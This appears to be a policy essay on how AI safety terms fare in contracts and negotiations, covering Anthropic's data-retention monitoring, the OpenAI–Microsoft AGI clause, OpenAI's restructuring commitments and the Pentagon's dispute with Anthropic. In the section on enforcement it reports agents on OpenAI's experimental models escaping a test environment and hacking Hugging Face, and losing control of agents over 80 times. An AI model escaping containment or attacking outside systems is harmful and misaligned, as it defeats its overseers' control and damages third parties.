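A precaution that raises an AI developer's prices would make switching to cheaper models more attractive to its customers, even if no contract penalises the precaution. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude models in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

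A dispute over stored data is a better test of how customers treat safety measures. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days. Many of them previously had *zero data retention*, which means the developer discards prompts and responses after processing each request.

Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. Stolen logins are also hard to spot without a record of normal use. Anthropic denied wanting the data for training its models. It later gave up possession of the data but kept the automated monitoring, which supports that explanation.

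The requirement was therefore close to a safety term, with the usual roles reversed. Customers had to accept monitoring, and Anthropic could insist on it or waive it. People who might be hurt by a misused model had no say in that choice.

Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. A business that adds a company to store sensitive data may have to notify its own clients and change its contracts with them. Some of the material was legally privileged or contained unpublished financial information. Unlike an airline that wants to save on training, these customers were also protecting outsiders, the clients whose secrets they held.

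Competition gave customers more bargaining power. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it wouldn't keep eligible customers' prompts or responses. OpenAI was also testing a system that would detect misuse across related interactions and send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic was backing away from its data retention requirement, Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

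Losing customers over the policy seems to have been a concern. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's prospectus discusses Fable's data retention issues, and he lists them among several reasons the company's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. The others include unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI, so it's hard to tell how much the policy contributed to the slowdown.

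### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Automated systems still search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. By late November, customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

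These negotiations produced a cheaper way to take a precaution, unlike Southwest's clause, which set a price on one. This result is much better for the public than dropping the requirement.

The public did lose some protection, though. Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. It had introduced the 30-day rule because checking each request separately and then discarding the data wasn't sufficient, so it accepted that weakness for those customers in the interim. Many of them may have been banks and other closely supervised firms, which would make the added risk smaller, but attackers can also steal a bank's login details.

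The new system also lets customers choose fully automated review, in which warnings go to their own staff and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. A company will usually act quickly if a thief is using its account, but it has less incentive to act if one of its own teams is using the model in a way that makes the company money and endangers other people.

### Promises that could make an AI precaution expensive

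No AI customer is publicly known to have a clause like Southwest's, but a developer could agree to one without thinking of it as a safety matter. For example, it might guarantee 100 large customers uninterrupted access to a model and promise to pay each of them $5 million if access stops "for any reason". If the developer then found a dangerous flaw, withdrawing the model would cost it $500 million.

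An exception for safety suspensions would solve this. Customers might fear that the developer would use the exception to excuse ordinary failures, so the contract could require the developer to show its findings to an independent evaluator. The developer would still lose sales while the model was unavailable, but it wouldn't also owe a penalty for the suspension.

Promises about future models need the same exception. When Boeing made its promise to Southwest, more than four years before the FAA decided on training, it couldn't know which precautions the finished plane would need. AI developers face similar uncertainty. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development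 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A pause like this would cost a developer more if it had promised customers a new model by a fixed date and agreed to pay for delays.

### Customers who want more monitoring

Some AI customers ask for stronger safeguards. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It reports that businesses have long monitored their staff for wrongdoing and now want help monitoring AI agents. Customers also wanted protection against cyberattacks that unfold over many sessions. One of the banks wrote that it had helped shape the safeguards because "our industry needs them".

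These statements appear in Anthropic's own announcement, which would naturally feature satisfied customers. Still, the demand is plausible, because a bank is often the first victim when someone steals its login details or an agent misbehaves inside its systems, and other people benefit when the bank protects itself. The victims of a biological weapon, however, would mostly be strangers to the bank, and Anthropic doesn't describe any customer asking it to monitor for such weapons.

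The customers accepted that monitoring as part of the deal, but Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, and they don't affect the price of using the models. Customers pay only what their cloud provider charges to store and move the data. The negotiations therefore provide little evidence about whether customers would keep a safeguard that protects strangers if they could get a discount by dropping it.

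## How OpenAI and its investors renegotiated mission terms, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence. The companies changed this clause twice and dropped it in April 2026, each time as part of a wider deal. A lender that waives a safety term usually has no duty to the public. OpenAI's position was different because the nonprofit that controlled it had a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

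OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, mainly to pay for computing. The nonprofit controlled the company, and investors could earn only a capped return. Any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

### From "pre-AGI technologies" to $100 billion

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI got money without having to build its own business, and it kept the rights to AGI, the technology its mission was about. Giving up any claim to AGI probably seemed a small sacrifice to Microsoft at the time.

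OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is hard to apply in a contract because the parties could disagree about which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", or how to measure whether a system outperforms people at it. OpenAI had said that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. If the board announced AGI early, OpenAI would keep for itself a technology that Microsoft had helped to pay for, and Microsoft might have to dispute the definition in court.

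In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The test gave Microsoft much better protection, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by announcing a scientific breakthrough. Microsoft would keep those rights until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay off its early investors in full. The agreement is confidential, so it isn't clear what OpenAI received for accepting the test specifically, but $12 billion of the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by April 2026 came after the first deal.

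The new test made the clause much less useful to the public because profit is a poor measure of danger. Microsoft's licence would still have covered a model that could help design a pathogen if the model earned little, and a harmless product could have ended the licence by selling extremely well.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, and Microsoft (2025) published the terms. If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim. That seems better for the public than a profit target, since experts could at least consider what a system can do.

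But the same agreement made the panel's decision matter much less. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Neither company has said publicly what those guardrails are. The panel's verdict would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to expire in 2030 anyway.

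The nonprofit therefore lost its power to keep AGI from Microsoft in October 2025. The clause lasted another six months, but its remaining terms mostly concerned money.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. By then Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and sell some of OpenAI's products on its cloud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft was concerned that this plan could violate its contract with OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's, reportedly negotiated the solution themselves.

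The companies announced the result on April 27. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and other commentators agreed. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). That share had reportedly been 20%.

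| Date | What OpenAI got | What Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion, and AGI stayed outside the licence | A licence to earlier technology |
| 2023 (reported) | More investment | A licence that lasted until OpenAI could earn about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | Support for its restructuring, and freedom to buy computing without offering Microsoft the deal first | Rights to models built after AGI, $250 billion of new cloud orders, and freedom to pursue AGI without OpenAI |
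| April 2026 | Freedom to sell on any cloud, and a cap on its payments to Microsoft | No more payments to OpenAI, and revenue through 2030 even if OpenAI builds AGI |

### Protection for the public, or a bargaining chip?

The original clause arguably protected the public, because it removed the largest investor's claim to the technology that could do the most harm. If the nonprofit had decided that the world was better off without a commercial version of AGI, Microsoft's licence would not have stopped it from withholding one. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) makes this point. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers and advocates. The statement quotes Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and calls the loss of that arrangement "poignant".

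The protection was always partial, though, because the clause restricted only Microsoft. OpenAI could have released AGI itself without any safety test, and it would have had more reason to do so if it didn't have to share the proceeds.

The clause also gave OpenAI a bargaining chip. Suppose a declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft $100 billion, and Microsoft thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would make one that withstood a challenge. Microsoft should then have been willing to pay up to $10 billion to remove the clause. As OpenAI's models improved, a declaration became more plausible, which strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position. Threatening to declare AGI after Microsoft had built data centres for OpenAI would also have been a form of hold-up. The clause's bargaining value didn't depend on whether AGI would be dangerous.

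The history fits the second reading better. OpenAI never declared AGI, and the companies changed the clause only when they were also changing how they divided money or control. Once the trigger became $100 billion in profit, the clause was hard to call a safety term.

But a nonprofit could give up a vague protective clause without betraying the people it protects, if it received something that did more for its mission. Before the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, reportedly owned about 2% of the old company, plus the right to all profits above the investors' caps. It now owns 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and will get more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

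It may still have been a bad trade. The right to profits above the caps would have been worth most if AGI made OpenAI enormously rich, which is the scenario the caps were meant for. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the old caps or the new share award for outsiders to compare them.

### Investors who could withdraw if the structure stayed

Other investors negotiated rights that worked directly against the nonprofit's control. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation from investors who could reportedly unwind their investment if it didn't become a for-profit company within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could reportedly shrink by $10 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by year's end.

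Like Boeing's promise to Southwest, these terms attached a financial penalty to keeping something that protected other people. The investors wanted shares without a cap on their returns, and the nonprofit's rights were an obstacle to that, so they had a reason to seek these terms even if they didn't want unsafe AI.

The SoftBank condition would probably have penalized OpenAI by less than $10 billion, because OpenAI would also have sold fewer shares. The 2024 condition was more threatening because, if investors had asked for their $6.6 billion back, OpenAI might have had to repay money it had already spent. A director who thought the old structure was safer would have had to weigh that safety against the risk of running out of cash.

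OpenAI argued that it had no good alternative. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024, said that OpenAI needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". The argument has some merit. A nonprofit whose company can't afford to train leading models has little influence over how AGI turns out, and its rivals may be less careful. Investors had accepted capped returns when OpenAI needed a few billion dollars, but they might not have accepted them for $40 billion.

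However, this argument mainly supports removing the caps on profit. It does much less to justify the rest of the December 2024 proposal, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and focused on charity. OpenAI abandoned that part in May 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The final structure has both ordinary shares and a nonprofit committee that can stop a release, so conventional equity evidently didn't require giving up all control over safety.

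SoftBank's deadline may also have helped the attorneys general. OpenAI wanted to finish restructuring by the end of 2025, and an objection from either state could have delayed it in court for much longer. Both officials could therefore ask for safety commitments while OpenAI badly wanted their consent. IFC likewise seems to have had more influence over the Mundra plant before making its loan.

### How business partners keep promises without suing

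Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the Amazon deal, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, but it negotiated with OpenAI instead of suing. Businesses usually behave this way. Stewart Macaulay interviewed businesspeople and lawyers in Wisconsin for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), and found that companies often settled disputes without mentioning their contracts or threatening to sue. They wanted to keep doing business together, and a lawsuit would probably have ended that.

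Ian Macneil, another law professor, developed this into a general theory in works such as *The New Social Contract* (1980). He argued that the parties to a one-off sale can fix all the terms at the start, but the parties to a long relationship can't foresee what they will need. Parties in a long relationship therefore expect to adjust the terms as they go, and preserving the relationship becomes a goal in itself. OpenAI and Microsoft fit this description well. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the April 2026 revision was at least their third since the start of 2025.

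A *relational contract* is an arrangement that both sides keep mainly because they value future dealings. The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy modelled such arrangements in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). In their model, the arrangement lasts only if the gain from breaking a promise is smaller than the value of the future business that the breach would destroy.

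In a simple version, let S be what the relationship is worth to a company each year. The *discount factor*, δ, is how much the company values a dollar next year compared with a dollar today. It is lower if the company is impatient or thinks the relationship may end for other reasons. A company that breaks its promise now loses S in every later year, which is worth

δS + δ²S + δ³S + … = **δS/(1−δ)**

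The company keeps its promise if its one-time gain from breaking it is less than this.

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by breaking a promise to a business partner. If S is $20 million and δ is 0.9, the future business is worth 0.9 × $20 million ÷ 0.1, or $180 million. The developer would lose $180 million to gain $50 million, so it keeps the promise, even if no court would enforce it.

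The result depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. If δ falls below about 0.71, the future business is worth less than $50 million and the developer breaks the promise. The developer also breaks it if both sides know that only three years of business remain, because those years are worth only $48.8 million. A better outside offer also raises the gain from a breach. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, a supplier's temptation depends partly on what it could get for its product elsewhere, and Amazon was offering OpenAI a lot.

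The formula does not include harm to outsiders. S is what the developer earns from the relationship, so a breach that costs the public $1 billion leaves the formula unchanged. The $180 million the developer could lose still exceeds $50 million, but the developer loses it only if its partner ends the relationship, and the partner may have no reason to.

Suppose the partner also gains $20 million a year. Breaking one promise would cost the partner $60 million a year. Breaking another, a safety term, would cost the partner nothing but would cost outsiders $1 billion.

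| | Commercial promise | Safety term |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from breaking it once | $50 million | $50 million |
| Partner's position if it stays and the developer keeps cheating | Loses $40 million a year | Still gains $20 million a year |
| Does the partner leave? | Yes | No, because leaving would cost it $180 million |
| What the developer loses in future business | $180 million | Nothing |
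| Developer's choice | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |

The partner leaves if the developer breaks the commercial promise, because staying has become a bad deal, but staying is as profitable as ever after a breach of the safety term. The developer can predict this, so the relationship gives it no reason to keep the safety term. A more valuable relationship makes the problem worse. If S were $200 million, the commercial promise would be ten times as secure, but punishing a breach of the safety term would cost the partner $1.8 billion.

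This simple model leaves out what a breach reveals about the developer. A partner that sees the developer cheat on safety may wonder whether it will also cheat on payments. Customers might also boycott both companies. Either reaction would lower the value of the relationship and give the developer a reason to comply. But the size of that loss depends on how partners and customers react, not on how much harm the breach does, and they can't react to a breach of a confidential clause if they never hear about it.

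Microsoft has a lot to lose by quarrelling with OpenAI. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Microsoft also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. When a deal threatened its exclusive rights, Microsoft chose to accept better revenue terms rather than sue. It would have even less reason to sue over a safety term that protected only the public. If it did complain, OpenAI could offer it another commercial concession that would not protect the public.

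### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's restructuring also needed the cooperation of two officials who had no shares in the company and didn't sell it anything. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, oversees OpenAI's nonprofit because Delaware is where it is incorporated. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, in exchange for commitments that include the following:

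- On safety and security questions, directors of the new company may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The chair of that committee can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

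These commitments are much closer to a safety term than the AGI clause was. The third would let the nonprofit stop a dangerous release, which the lender in the earlier example declined to do.

Some terms of the agreement between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) are weaker than they first appear. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. OpenAI must give Attorney General Bonta 21 days' notice before a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The agreement doesn't give him a veto, but he could go to court during those 21 days.

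OpenAI's charter has a similar problem. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. Delaware's announcement describes the charter's principles as binding on how the company pursues its mission, but the California agreement requires the company only to publish the charter. Not For Private Gain doubts that the promise to stop competing is legally binding, because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

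### Who can enforce the commitments

Bonta signed the California agreement on behalf of the people of the state, and OpenAI's nonprofit is the only other party. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't end it alone, whereas CGPL ended its obligations to IFC by repaying its loan. But a future attorney general could agree to end it, much as the parties to a private contract can often cancel an outsider's rights.

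In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general therefore represents everyone, but members of the public generally can't sue if she does nothing.

The attorneys general can also act without relying on the terms of the 2025 commitments, because the nonprofit's directors owe legal duties to its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, either official could intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to win because a court would have to determine why the committee members voted as they did. Written records made at the time of each decision would help, and Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general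 to demand them.

The main enforcer inside OpenAI is its nonprofit, which is hardly independent of the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy assessment of the agreement's first year, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee when the restructuring took effect, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding a second director from outside the company's board. A director who approves a release for the company may also have to decide, for the nonprofit, whether to block it.

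Like OpenAI's other shareholders, the nonprofit gains when a release raises the company's value, and the award for a tenfold rise gives it another reason to want fast growth. Unlike the others, it must put its mission first, but it still has a financial conflict of interest. Outside shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12 months with a two-thirds vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

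Weissman's criticism may be too strong, since a committee can change decisions in private without formally blocking a release. But this also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a committee works. The September 2024 document that details the committee's powers was still not public when Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring.

### Why Musk's lawsuit didn't settle the question

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, tried to enforce its original mission by suing OpenAI and Altman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that they had turned a charity into a business. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a jury deliberated for about two hours in May 2026 and decided that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit for suing was three years, and that the judge agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims.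 Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so the case leaves open whether a donor with a timely claim could win. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations.

A time limit on suing is a particular obstacle when a mission changes gradually. Someone who sued over the 2019 investment could have shown little harm, and someone who waited until the nonprofit lost its rights to AGI might have faced the argument that the change began years earlier. Musk was rich enough to pay for a long trial, unlike most people who share the public's interest in OpenAI's mission. He also had a rival AI company, xAI, and few people that rich have only the public's interest in mind.

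The trial produced evidence that others could use. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement in light of that evidence (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). But the coalition isn't a party to the agreement and has no right of its own under it.

### Has anyone enforced them?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have both taken action against OpenAI, but neither is known to have sued for a breach of the 2025 commitments. Both began investigating after hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Delaware served OpenAI with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued the company in November.

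The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to OpenAI whether or not it has signed an agreement. The California Attorney General's Office didn't mention the 2025 agreement when it announced the case.

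There are plausible reasons for that choice. The agreement sets no penalties, whereas the complaint asks for civil penalties and a court order to end the danger. The committee's clearest power is to halt the release of a model, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The committee also oversees safety during development, so Bonta might have argued that it failed to do its job. But he would then have had to prove what the committee knew and what it should have done, while under nuisance law he can focus on the danger itself.

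The agreement may not have given him much useful information either. It entitles his office to quarterly meetings with senior company staff and timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the meetings were a poor substitute for the power to demand documents.

An attorney general, like Microsoft, can have something to lose from a fight with OpenAI. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, where it employs thousands of people. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise alongside the ones about charitable assets and safety. The promise helps the state's economy but doesn't make anyone safer, and it gives California a reason to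 stay on good terms with OpenAI. Bonta still sued a year later. He is an elected official, and the attack was public and alarming, so he may have had more to lose by doing nothing. He would face far less pressure to act if a safety committee quietly approved a risky model.

The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. If Bonta wins, the court could give orders directly to the nonprofit that was supposed to supervise the company's safety decisions.

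## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop two usage limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon differed from most of the earlier cases, in which a developer's or supplier's counterparty chose whether to enforce a safety term, because here the developer held the terms and its customer wanted them removed. Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits mostly protected outsiders, such as Americans whose records an agency might search, who would have had difficulty enforcing them because of the presumption against public suits on government contracts.

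Anthropic was therefore the promisee, and the Pentagon was asking it for a waiver. Anthropic refused, even though the Pentagon threatened to cut it off from every company that works with the military.

### The demand and the deadline

The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and so do the court documents.)

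American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic built models called Claude Gov for this work and loosened its usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

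In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its remaining restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It kept the surveillance limit because it thought AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

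On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

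Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

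### A promise that Anthropic couldn't check

Judge Lin found that the two limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means and couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov did have a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic couldn't change it or shut it down.

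Anthropic would therefore have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Suppose an agency would gain $10 million by breaking a limit but lose $30 million if Anthropic found out and ended the contract. The agency has an expected gain from the breach if the chance of discovery is below one in three. At a 5% chance, its expected loss from discovery is $1.5 million, far less than the $10 million gain.

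The limits may have had more effect than that calculation suggests. The Pentagon employs many lawyers, and an official who ordered a prohibited use might have had to explain it to them. The department also tried hard to remove the limits, which would be odd if it had planned to ignore them.

Anthropic is known to have asked about a military use only once, when an executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the memo that justified the designation, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. But Amodei had already told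 the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has few ways to find out other than asking. If asking can contribute to a blacklisting, other developers will probably ask less often.

### How hold-up works

Each side accused the other of improper pressure. The economics of *hold-up* helps assess these accusations because it describes how one partner can exploit investments that the other can't recover.

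Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian used the example of a printing press to explain the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer to just over $3,500 and keep nearly $2,000 a day that it had agreed to pay. The owner will still accept, because no other customer would pay more.

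The same thing can happen to an AI developer. Suppose it spends $30 million adapting a model to an agency's classified systems, under a contract that just covers the cost. The adapted model would be worth only $5 million to other customers. The $25 million difference is the *quasi-rent*, the part of the investment's value that depends on this relationship. Once the developer has spent the money, the agency can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms, and the developer is better off conceding anything it values at less than $25 million than losing the contract.

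The concession could be a safety term. If the developer values its usage limits at $10 million, counting its reputation and its own share of any harm, it will give them up to keep the customer, even if they are worth $1 billion to outsiders.

Competition often doesn't prevent this, for reasons Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Before they sign, an agency can choose among several developers and a developer can choose among several customers. Afterwards, both have made investments suited only to working with each other, so their alternatives are much worse. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". A detailed contract helps, but nobody can write one that covers every future dispute.

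In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Oliver Hart and John Moore studied how the fear of hold-up affects investment and who should own what. If the developer in the example expects to renegotiate and split the quasi-rent equally, it will expect to receive $5 million plus $12.5 million, or $17.5 million, for work that costs $30 million. It will therefore refuse to do the work unless the agency pays in advance or offers some other protection. In their theory, an asset's owner decides how to use it when the contract doesn't specify, which strengthens the owner's position in a renegotiation. Control of the computers that run a model has a similar effect. An agency with a copy of the model on its own systems can keep using it during a dispute, but a developer that runs the model itself can switch it off.

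It is less clear how often hold-up happens. Klein, Crawford and Alchian's best-known example was Fisher Body, a car-body maker that supposedly exploited General Motors in the 1920s. Ronald Coase later examined the evidence and concluded that Fisher Body hadn't done so. Companies that want future business have good reason not to exploit their partners, as in the relational contracts described earlier.

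### Who was holding up whom?

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. Suppose the agency in the example has spent $40 million building software and procedures around the model, and only $10 million of that would be useful with another supplier. Its quasi-rent is $30 million, so the developer could threaten the agency as well. If either side ends the contract, the developer loses $25 million and the agency loses $30 million, which makes both threats less believable.

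There is good evidence of this dependence. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

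Hegseth accused Anthropic of exploiting the military's dependence and said that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The timing doesn't fit that accusation, because a company practising hold-up makes new demands after its customer has become dependent, and Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms for the Pentagon all along. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have reduced Anthropic's power over it.

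Michael had a better argument. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation can't switch suppliers, so whoever answers the phone could demand almost anything in return for the exception. Even a well-meaning executive might take too long to decide. A rule with no exceptions would give the developer less of this power, though it would also prohibit some uses both sides thought harmless.

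The Pentagon's demand resembles hold-up more closely. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for about two years, and asked Anthropic to drop them after the company had gone through vetting and built models for military use. But the parties were negotiating a new deployment, and a customer may reasonably ask for new terms in a new deal. If the Pentagon had threatened only to stop buying, Anthropic could have refused with little risk to its business. The $200 million agreement was worth about 0.02% of Anthropic's value in June 2026.

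### Threats that only a government can make

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business with other customers, whereas a private customer that leaves can take away only what the supplier gains from their relationship. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the agreement. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

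Such a penalty makes refusal much more expensive. In the earlier calculation, the developer could lose $25 million by refusing an ordinary customer, so it keeps its limits if it values them at more than that. If refusal also brings a $2 billion penalty, it keeps them only if it values them at more than $2.025 billion, and few developers could afford to lose that much.

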